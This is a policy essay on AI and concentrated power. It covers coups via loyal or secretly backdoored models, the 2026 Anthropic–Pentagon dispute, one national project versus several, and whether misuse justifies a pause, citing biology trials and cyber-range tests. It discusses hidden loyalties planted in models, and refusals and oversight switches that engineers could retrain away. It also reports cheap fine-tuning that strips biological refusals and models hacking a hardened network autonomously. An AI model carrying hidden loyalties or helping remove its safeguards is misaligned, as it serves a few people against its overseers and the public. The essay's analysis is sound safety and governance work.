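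Most of the paper's remedies would restore other people's ability to obstruct a coup. Developers would train their models to refuse to help anyone with a coup, including their own executives and government customers. Outside experts would check models for hidden loyalties, and companies would keep records of how their staff use the best systems. Several independent bodies would have access to those systems, so that no one group could get far ahead of the rest. Governments would spread control of military AI among several people and avoid putting all AI development in one project unless other dangers required it.

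A rule against helping with coups would work best in obvious cases, such as an order to arrest the legislature. An order to police a city during a disputed emergency is harder to judge, and courts might take months to decide whether it was legal. An engineer who can retrain the model can also remove the rule, so no one should be able to approve a change alone.

A national project built to beat China would probably be fast, secret and centralised, and each of these would make the three dangers worse.

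| | AI loyal to a few leaders | Hidden loyalties | Exclusive access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | The army adopts AI before lawmakers decide whom it should obey | Inspectors have less time to examine each model | A lead of a few months becomes a large gap in ability |
| Secrecy | Courts and legislators can't see the AI's instructions | Fewer outsiders look for tampering | Nobody else knows what the project can do |
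| Centralisation | One chain of command directs every system | One altered model reaches every user | No competitor has anything comparable |

Some secrecy is necessary, because a project loses its lead if China steals its models. But the project can protect its methods without hiding how the AI is used. Legislators and auditors with security clearances could see what the AI can do, who is using it and what instructions it has, without learning how to build it.

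### Amodei's limits on democratic governments

Amodei wants democracies to have the strongest AI but to restrict their own use of it. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* completely rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda directed at a government's own people. He considers the same tools legitimate against autocracies abroad. He also accepts that democracies may need autonomous weapons and AI strategists to defend themselves, but worries about too few "fingers on the button", meaning a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

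In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei turns these worries into proposals for American law:

- Fully autonomous weapons should answer to courts and legislatures as well as commanders. Judges or a legal review panel could hold an off-switch, or developers could train the weapons to seek out legitimate oversight and respond to it.
- Nobody should use such weapons inside the country, including the police.
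- The government should no longer be able to buy the data that Americans have given to private companies and analyse it in bulk.
- Anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government is using against them.

The off-switch comes closest to replacing the soldier who refuses an order, because it would let someone other than the operator stop the weapon. Easy alignment would help, since developers could train the weapon to obey a judge as reliably as it obeys a general. But the general's engineers could later retrain it to ignore the judge. The judges would need a switch that the army can't disconnect and enough technical staff to know whether it still works.

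The distinction between home and abroad is harder to maintain, because a propaganda system built to reach voters in an autocracy could reach voters at home with new instructions. The Decoder notes that Claude reaches classified government networks partly through Palantir, a company whose software American immigration officers also use to track down migrants. This doesn't break Amodei's rules, but it shows how easily one supplier's tools can serve both foreign defence and domestic enforcement.

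### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over Claude tested who decides what a government may do with an AI system. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was using a version of Claude under a contract that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

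In February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that the Pentagon had other suppliers that would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and the Pentagon applied the label.

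Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising the government's views on AI. The judge added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude on military systems.

On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design so that it would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot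 Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The case was still open in November, and Morse thinks a rehearing is likely (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Anthropic had different reasons for its two restrictions. It objected to autonomous warfare because it thought Claude could not yet do it reliably enough, an objection that better AI would remove. It objected to mass surveillance because AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to deal with, and better AI makes this problem worse. Agreeing to "all lawful uses" protects people only as well as the law does, and bulk purchases of personal data are currently lawful.

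The Pentagon's argument also has some force, because a private company that can veto what a democracy's army does is itself an unaccountable power. Amodei agrees that private companies don't make military decisions, and he thinks companies need checks as much as governments do. He mentions the East India Company, which came to act like a state. It would be better for Congress to set these limits than for a company and a Pentagon official to negotiate them by email.

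The restrictions were weak because they were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon was using Claude. Training Claude to refuse would have been stronger, but the appeals court was worried about that possibility. A developer that trained its models to refuse to help with a coup might meet the same objection. A law requiring every military supplier to train its models this way would avoid the problem, because nobody could treat the refusal as sabotage.

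A supplier has more power when it has something its competitors lack. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that in May, even while government lawyers were defending the label, officials were working out how to use Anthropic's most powerful model against cyber threats. But for most uses the Pentagon could turn to another supplier.

### One national project or several

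Having several AI companies can offer some protection even if the government turns to another when one refuses. Anthropic was able to refuse in public, take the government to court and stay in business. Engineers in a single secret project who had the same objection would have to persuade their superiors, resign or leak classified information.

Hadshar and Davidson compare one Western project with several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they wrote before the coups paper. They think a single project is probably worse because it concentrates power, but they are very unsure and advise others not to be confident either.

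A single project would have no competitors with both the expertise to spot wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. And it would be closer to the government, because a president can pay close attention to one project more easily than to five.

As an invented example, suppose each project has a 5 percent chance of containing a hidden loyalty. With three independent projects, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 14 percent, but the chance that all three are compromised is only about one in 8,000. Several projects are therefore safer for democracy than one if they are close enough that the honest ones can stop a compromised one. If one project is too far ahead for the others to stop, having several may be worse.

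The main argument for merging is that American companies would no longer race each other and could take more care. Forethought expects this benefit to be smaller than it seems, because regulation could slow all the companies down and competition gives them some reason to look safer than their rivals. If alignment is easy, the benefit is smaller still, while the danger from concentrated power is at least as large.

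It is unclear whether merging American projects would help against China. Pooling all their computing power could widen the American lead and leave more time to slow down later. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and a large government project could be bureaucratic and less inventive. A project that the government had created to beat China might also be politically harder to slow down.

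The effect of merging on security is just as uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best defences, but it would also be a more attractive target. Merging might make theft by criminals less likely but do little to stop China, which has the resources for a serious attempt. The security argument for merging is therefore stronger for someone mainly worried about misuse than for someone mainly worried about China.

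A compromise would let one project train the largest models but ban it from doing anything else with them. Private companies would adapt the models and compete to sell them. This would keep some of the benefits of competition, although every product would still depend on one source. Forethought's objection to safeguards inside a central project applies here too. Competing companies have to sell their systems to survive, but a single project would share its models only because of a policy the government could reverse. The project would also be more able to ignore its limits as its AI became more powerful.

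### What a winner should do next

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that after a fast enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could decide what happens to the world. The project might give power back by publishing its models or by handing them to political leaders, but nobody else could require it to. Publishing the models would spread power but also make misuse easier, while handing them to a president would only move power from one small group to another.

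David Matolcsi, who works at the European AI Office and was writing in a personal capacity, argued in 2026 that the winner should stop making AI more capable for a long time, because there would no longer be a race to justify hurrying. He expects that within our lifetime some country or coalition will gain military supremacy that nobody can challenge, through either a war or a treaty like Plan A. He thinks it unlikely that hostile powers will keep developing better AI forever without any of them getting far enough ahead to disarm the others. He would prefer a pause before any of this happens.

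He also thinks AI far less capable than superintelligence could keep the peace. A large number of systems about as capable as brilliant people could watch for hidden weapons and secret AI projects in every country. Their task would be narrow, so developers would not have to get every value right. Going further would require each generation of AI to be wise enough to build the next, and people would eventually be unable to understand the systems that resulted. He suggests setting dates in advance for increases in capability, such as allowing the next one after 100 years.

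Easy alignment assumes that known methods keep working on much more capable systems, which undermines part of this argument. Two of his worries remain. One is that AI might become so persuasive that its obedience means little, because it could shape what its operators ask for. The other is that people may not have enough time to give meaningful consent. Under Plan A, they would have five to ten years, or about two election cycles, to understand and accept the move to superintelligence, and he doubts that is enough.

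In Bostrom's model, a century-long pause would be very bad for people alive today, unless the AI that policed the world also helped researchers slow ageing.

One of several commenters who disagreed with Matolcsi doubted that supremacy is as natural an outcome as he thinks. In 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something unforeseen happened, by 2000 the world would see a global war, a world government or a collapse in population, but none of these happened. Matolcsi replied that Russell was unlucky, because nobody managed to build reliable defences against nuclear missiles and so the nuclear balance lasted. He expects AI to speed up military technology again.

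Another commenter argued that by the time AI has enough force to police the world, people no longer control what happens next. At that point, the commenter said, either the AI can be trusted to manage the step to superintelligence or the disaster has already happened. Matolcsi answered that keeping the peace takes far less wisdom than managing that step. He imagined AIs about as thoughtful and well-meaning as the average researcher at an AI company. He would trust a large group of them, with some checks, to enforce a few rules, but not to decide what a superintelligence should value. The distinction is reasonable, and many countries treat their own armies similarly.

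The objection that matters most for democracy came from a commenter who expected permanent stagnation if the winner cared more about keeping power than about improving the world. The commenter thought this likely if today's political leaders or heads of AI companies won, and would trust a thoughtful AI more. Matolcsi accepts that the world might stagnate but thinks rushing to superintelligence is more dangerous.

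Matolcsi's pause would leave the winner with surveillance of every country and an army that no group of people could defeat. If that army obeyed one government, a pause would give that government a century in which nobody could challenge it. Matolcsi would have the AI serve an agreement between the major powers, with enough force to stop any one of them from withdrawing or switching off the surveillance. That is safer than an army loyal to one president, but a country that had just won a war would have little reason to agree to it. Other countries, courts and legislatures would therefore need a share of control over the AI before anyone had won, while they could still insist on it.

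## Whether misuse alone can justify a pause

Sharing control of AI among several governments, courts and legislatures makes it harder for one leader to seize power, but it does little to stop a small private group from using AI to kill. The more widely powerful AI spreads, the more likely somebody is to try. Some people think this risk is reason enough to stop building more capable systems, even if every system does what its operators intend.

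### The argument in four steps

The argument goes like this:

1. Coming AI systems will let small groups cause catastrophic harm.
2. Some groups will try.
3. Even one success would be intolerable.
4. Only stopping the frontier can prevent it.

None of these steps involves AI escaping control, so easy alignment doesn't directly refute any of them. The first three come largely from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

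Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but nobody knew in advance that bombs would be hard to make. If a bomb had needed only glass, metal and a battery, governments would have struggled to keep the secret or ban the ingredients, and sooner or later people would have destroyed many cities.

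Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no institution can reliably settle the most serious problems between states, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

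Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, applies the idea to superintelligence. He argues that any deep understanding of nature can be used for good or harm. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons. An AI that greatly speeds up science would therefore make dangerous discoveries as well as useful ones, perhaps including what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could end humanity. Nobody knows of one yet. Nielsen thinks the danger comes from the power itself, whether people or machines use it.

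Neither of them recommends a frontier pause, so the fourth step needs its own argument. Bostrom thinks that giving up technological progress in general is hopeless and would be a catastrophe if it worked. He would rather delay the most dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect against them. Nielsen wants more work on institutions and defences outside the AI companies.

### Would anyone try?

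There is good historical evidence for the second step. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had gained more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists, and its leaders set out to bring about the apocalypse. Nielsen quotes a historian who says the police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. It failed to achieve its aim mostly because it lacked skill, which AI might give to the next such group.

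The danger depends on how many groups try and how likely each is to succeed. If 100 groups each had a 1 percent chance of success in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeded that year would be about 63 percent. If each had a one in 10,000 chance, that combined chance would be about 1 percent.

Bostrom points out that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take. Suppose there are a million potential attackers, and the number needed to destroy civilisation could be anything from one to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely. Cutting the attackers to 500,000 lowers the risk by only 5 percent. Halving the risk would require cutting them to 1,000. The same reasoning applies to safeguards against misuse, so stopping most attackers may not be nearly enough.

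In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts the first step. He writes that people often say small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs or hacking, but that he has yet to see data showing such a trend. He also warns against basing policy on extreme and very unlikely cases. Since then, researchers have begun to measure how much AI helps, and the results for biology are very different from those for hacking.

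### A trial with beginners in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2025 that tested whether AI helps beginners do practical laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

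Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked without teachers or written protocols. The assessors did not know which participants had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, which was the study's main measure, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69 percent of the AI group succeeded compared with 55 percent of the other group, although this could have been chance. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

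This is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. So few people in either group finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Forecasters had expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to finish.

A real attacker's task would be harder in some ways. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants didn't have to combine the steps into one project. But a real attacker might have some training, which would make it easier to spot a model's mistakes, such as the wrong DNA sequences that models often gave in the trial. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Models have also improved a lot since the trial.

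Developers had already taken a more cautious view. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological and similar weapons. The trial, which included models from the same series, found at most a modest benefit. This result is compatible with Anthropic's decision, which was a precaution and did not depend on a finding that the danger existed. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that AI, which already poses risks to cybersecurity, might soon pose biological risks too. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life-science research model, lists biological safeguards and access based on trust.

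### Simulated company networks

The evidence on hacking is much stronger. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks models to break into simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI.

By December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported success on a much harder range, which simulates a company that does sensitive research. The range has strong security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. The models received no help beyond the goal of gaining administrative control of the research systems. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded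 in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra's runs.

AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. One of the usual Windows protections was also off for technical reasons, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The simulated network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most real ones. So the test shows that a model can get through a hardened network on its own, but not that it could beat a competent security team.

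The company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the hardest category, "Elite".

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach that level. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

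Actual attacks have changed more slowly. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Alexander Martin, 2026), an article in The Record, reported that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. In November, Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a clear increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency blamed hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and a frontier pause would not take these tools away from them.

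Hacking also fits the third step badly. An attack on a power grid in winter could kill thousands of people, but that is far fewer than 15 percent of humanity, which is more than a billion. Hackers could cause a disaster on that scale only by attacking many vital systems at once or by triggering something deadlier, such as a nuclear war. A pathogen is different because it spreads by itself. Bostrom imagines a world where five people with moderate skills could make a weapon in a year. If each team could make only one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if it could make a disease capable of killing billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

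### Better refusals and stolen models

Easy alignment would make models better at refusing dangerous requests, because a developer that can make a model behave as intended can also make it refuse them, however cleverly they are worded. Reliability matters because attackers can keep trying. If a safeguard stops 99.9 percent of attempts, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. If it stops all but one in a million, the chance is 0.1 percent. In practice, the developer might also notice the attempts and close the account.

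A perfectly aligned model may still be unable to identify its user. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist could ask the same question about a virus, and a patient terrorist could split a project into questions that each look harmless. The developer has to decide how much useful research to block to stop a few attackers. If alignment is easy, the model will follow that decision faithfully, but the decision will be just as hard to make. Nielsen adds that armies and open-source developers will set different limits.

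Refusals also stop working once someone else controls the model's weights. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that retraining an openly available model to be far more helpful with pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars. Easy alignment could make retraining more effective, because a thief could use the developer's own methods to make the model obey. Easy alignment would also remove the risk that the AI turns on the person misusing it, as it would for someone using AI to stage a coup.

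Easy alignment therefore reduces misuse overall if the best models stay on well-guarded servers, but it could increase misuse if they leak or if equally capable models are soon free to download. In 2025, downloadable models were six to ten months behind the frontier in hacking. AISI later found a smaller gap, though it warned that this might not hold after the big advances of spring 2026. With gaps this small, refusals by the leading models would keep a new hacking ability from attackers for only months.

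Nielsen also worries that alignment work speeds up AI development. Training on human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to be a popular product, and its success drew huge sums of money into AI. He fears that many alignment researchers have made a catastrophe more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong. This is mainly an argument about what researchers should work on. If alignment is already easy, much of that acceleration has already happened, and withholding alignment research would not undo it.

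### When a pause beats weaker measures

A frontier pause can prevent misuse only if the danger comes from abilities that no AI system has yet. Hacking mostly fails this condition, since existing models are already very good at it. Biology may still meet it, because nobody has shown that today's models can guide a small group through every step of making a pandemic weapon. The pause also has to cover developers who publish their models' weights and developers in other countries, or the dangerous ability will appear anyway.

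Misuse alone can justify a pause only if safeguards and limited release are also inadequate. If a developer can keep a model secure and let only trusted people use its dangerous abilities, there is little reason to stop the developer from building it.

Finally, people have to use the extra time to build defences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous system will arrive in one year and defences against it will be ready in five. People are then exposed for four years, each with a 2 percent risk of catastrophe. If a pause delays the system by two years and work on defences continues, they are exposed for only two years. But if nobody starts on the defences until the system arrives, the four years of exposure still happen, only later. The table shows the total risk of catastrophe.

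| | No pause | Two-year pause, used for defence | Two-year pause, not used |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effective safeguards | 7.8% | 4.0% | 7.8% |
| Safeguards remove 80% of the risk | 1.6% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

In this example, safeguards alone do better than a pause alone, and adding a pause to them gains only another 0.8 percentage points. In Bostrom's model of delay, people alive today would lose about 5 points from a two-year wait if the delayed system were the one that would cure ageing. Someone who also cares about future generations might still want the pause, at least if the catastrophe could cause extinction.

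The best reason to expect measures weaker than a pause to fail is that dangerous abilities may be impossible to separate from useful ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working independently. If the same is true of biology, nobody will be able to build a much better research assistant without also building a much better adviser on weapons. Bostrom's advice to slow only the dangerous technologies would then be hard to follow, because the same model would have both the dangerous and the useful abilities.

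This strengthens the fourth step but doesn't establish it. An ability is much less dangerous inside a guarded data centre than in the hands of a cult. The case for stopping development therefore depends on how likely developers are to lose control of their models' weights, and on how soon others will build something similar and publish it.

People can sometimes stop a line of research narrower than frontier AI. Nielsen describes how scientists trying to create mirror bacteria, artificial organisms that immune systems might not recognise, publicly gave up the work after concluding that it might cause mass extinctions. The rest of biology carried on. A worldwide halt to frontier AI would give up a much larger body of useful research to avoid dangers that nobody can yet name.

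### What defenders lose in a pause

Defenders benefit from having the best models first, as the makers of Firefox did with Claude Mythos Preview. If frontier development stopped while developers of published models kept catching up, attackers would eventually have tools as capable as the defenders'. With published models six to ten months behind the frontier, a year-long pause might be long enough for that to happen, which would make hacking more dangerous.

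Better models might not favour defenders, though. Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so attacks are likely to grow while automated defences struggle to keep up. A head start may also be less useful in biology, because even if AI could design a vaccine in days, people would still have to test it, manufacture it and distribute it to billions of people.

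Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply to his argument is that society will stop attackers in other ways, as it usually has. Governments can control the equipment for making DNA, companies can screen orders, police can investigate, and AI can help with all of this. Nielsen agrees that this works well for most new technologies, but he doubts institutions can keep up with sudden leaps. Even experts can fail to see such leaps coming, as when Admiral William Leahy, an explosives expert, told President Truman before the first nuclear test that the atomic bomb would never go off.

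AI's hacking ability has improved faster than most institutions change. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold each year. This is a reason to worry about relying on improvised responses, but slowing AI progress might be enough to address that worry without a pause.

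A government could also test each model and block only the dangerous ones. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes rules like those for aircraft. Independent experts would test the largest models for four dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed. He accepts that later systems might be more like nuclear materials than aircraft and might need stricter rules.

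Blocking only the release of dangerous models lets harmless ones go ahead, but someone could steal a finished model before its release. Testing would have to begin during training, and developers would need strong security, which Amodei's proposal also requires. Tests can also overstate a model's danger. Hong and colleagues point out that models that beat experts on written biology questions gave beginners little help in the laboratory. A test that understated the danger could be disastrous.

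OpenAI's treatment of Astra combined several of these measures. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the company paused the model about a month before release because it had triggered OpenAI's safety protocols. *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (ITmedia NEWS, 2026) ("OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra to some organisations; cyber ability is the first to reach Critical") reports that OpenAI limited the released version to defensive uses and would open stronger functions to defenders in stages. So a developer can pause when it measures a dangerous ability and then resume under tighter limits. But OpenAI itself set the threshold and decided when to resume, while competing with companies that had not paused.

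### How much of a pause misuse supports

The danger of hacking does not justify a pause in frontier AI development at present. Attackers already have useful models, society can recover from most attacks, and a pause would take away defenders' head start. The danger does justify restricting or blocking the release of particular models.

Biological misuse makes a better case for a conditional pause. Governments could agree in advance to halt training of more capable systems if tests showed that a model could help a small group get most of the way to a pandemic weapon, and if developers could not show that refusals and security would prevent such groups from getting that help. They should also agree which defences must be ready before training resumes. The public evidence doesn't show that AI has reached this point, but the best of it comes from models more than a year old. Repeating the trial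 with current models, more participants and some people with laboratory training would do a lot to show how close AI is.

Supporters of a full pause starting now would have to make the stronger claim that the next generation of AI might find a recipe for ruin, that tests would probably not reveal this in time, and that a single leak would be enough to cause disaster. Nobody can rule this out now or will be able to after a five-year pause, because no experiment can show that there are no such recipes left to find. The same worry would apply, more weakly, to any large increase in the speed of science.

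Anyone convinced by this claim therefore needs a lasting way to stop attackers, and a temporary pause can only provide time to build one. Bostrom's most extreme version is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device that sends video and sound to AI systems, and officers step in when the AI flags something suspicious. Reliable AI would make this system much easier to run, but the system would also give whoever controlled it an extraordinary ability to find and stop political opponents.

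## Restricting dangerous capabilities instead of pausing the frontier

Easy alignment makes it less important whether anyone builds a model with dangerous capabilities and more important who can use it. A model that might escape human control is dangerous whoever builds it, so the natural remedy is for nobody to build it. If it reliably follows instructions, the danger depends mostly on who gives them. Ten vetted laboratories could probably work safely with a model that can explain how to make a pandemic virus. But if, hypothetically, one person in 100,000 would use it for mass murder, a million users would include about ten such people.

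Nonproliferation limits who can use dangerous capabilities instead of limiting research, so it offers no protection from those who are trusted with access. A government that wanted to use obedient AI against its own citizens would probably be among the first approved users.

### Chips, weights and safeguards

*Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks and colleagues set out their theory of sabotage between great powers, also contains a detailed plan for nonproliferation. They want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small rogue states, but don't expect to keep it from China. The plan has three parts: compute security, information security and AI security.

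Compute security means tracking advanced chips, much as governments track enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the buyer, and owners would report resales and moves. Inspectors would compare data centres with these records and confirm that owners had scrapped the chips they listed as obsolete. A chip can also work out its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several known points. That is usually enough to identify the country, and the chip could switch itself off in a country where it wasn't allowed. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that this would reduce smuggling without ending it.

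They want companies to have enough information security to protect model weights and research secrets from well-funded terrorists and from employees who would leak a model on principle, but they think keeping out a superpower is implausible. It would take years, and American companies would lose their Chinese researchers, who make up a tenth or more of the research staff at most of these companies. They worry more about published weights than about Chinese spies, because terrorists can use a published model and nobody can recall it. They therefore propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

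AI security covers safeguards on how models are used. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and separate filters check the questions and answers. "Circuit breakers" interrupt a model when its internal activity suggests it is working on a weapon. Identity checks let a developer answer a known virologist's question while refusing the same question from an anonymous account. Hendrycks and colleagues would make developers partly liable for serious misuse instead of requiring licences, because the best safeguards change every year and few officials could keep up.

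Each pillar depends on the others. Safeguards work only while the developer controls the weights, and guarding the weights helps only until somebody else trains an equally capable model. In the long run, the plan therefore relies heavily on controlling chips. In support, Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. This is good evidence that developers with more chips build better models, but it doesn't show that matching today's best model will still take as many chips in five years.

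### Toner's objection

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, is partly a reply to this plan. Toner accepts that terrorists may soon be able to cause a catastrophe with AI, but disagrees that only strict, lasting nonproliferation can deal with the danger.

She reasons that reaching the frontier gets more expensive every year, while reproducing a fixed capability level gets cheaper. The risk of misuse depends on a fixed capability level, because a model that can help a beginner make smallpox is still dangerous after better models appear.

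Toner imagines nuclear technology developing in the same way, with a bomb needing less uranium and less enrichment every year. At first, inspectors would only have to watch large stocks and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would intrude on more and more people while catching a smaller share of the bombs.

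The same thing would happen to chip tracking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a model with a dangerous capability takes 100,000 chips at first, and that the number falls by two-thirds each year. It would take about 3,700 chips after three years, about 140 after six and only eight after nearly nine. A licensing system could track 100,000 chips in one building, but to find every set of eight it would have to monitor garages and university offices.

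One possible answer is that whoever has the most advanced models can use them to defend everyone else, for example by designing vaccines against viruses that an older model helped to create. Toner thinks this will work to some extent in some cases. She treats it as one part of preparing for the capability to become widely available, not as a reason to think it never will.

She still supports keeping new models private for months or years, since the delay gives people time to build defences. She also sees a use for chip export controls at the frontier, where they can reduce the number of countries or companies able to build the largest computing clusters. She says her argument does not apply to the danger of AI escaping control, which she is much less confident that people could adapt to.

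She suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation would accept all this. In her experience, they often worry about AI takeover at least as much as terrorism, and want a delay of only a year or two. They talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable, so their listeners understandably think they want permanent controls. Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception, because their plan targets misuse and has no end date.

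### How quickly capabilities have become cheaper

Britain's AI Security Institute measured part of this fall in cost in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released about five months later, cost 28 cents, about 2% as much. Another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

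These are advertised prices for using a model, so they partly reflect how much profit each company wants to make and don't directly measure the cost of training. But an attacker who can download a finished model doesn't have to train one, so the important question is how soon somebody publishes one that is good enough.

Several groups have estimated this delay. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds the date when a closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a general index. Epoch AI, a research group, calculates an average gap on its own general index. AISI's estimates cover only hacking, and so do the Epoch AI figures that Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 sets of test questions, some public and some private.

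| What was measured | Source | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| General ability, best open-weight model, December 2026 | Raschka | 3 months |
| General ability, best American open-weight model, December 2026 | Raschka | 6 months |
| Hacking, July 2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 | Mantell and Stewart | 6 to 7 months |
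| Public test questions | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months |
| Private test questions | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |

The larger gap on private questions suggests that public tests overstate the abilities of open-weight models, perhaps because developers have trained on similar material. AISI and Epoch AI use different hacking tests, so their figures don't show that the gap grew between July and October. The comparisons also leave out the leading companies' unreleased models. Even so, every estimate falls between three and ten months, which is very short for a policy meant to last indefinitely.

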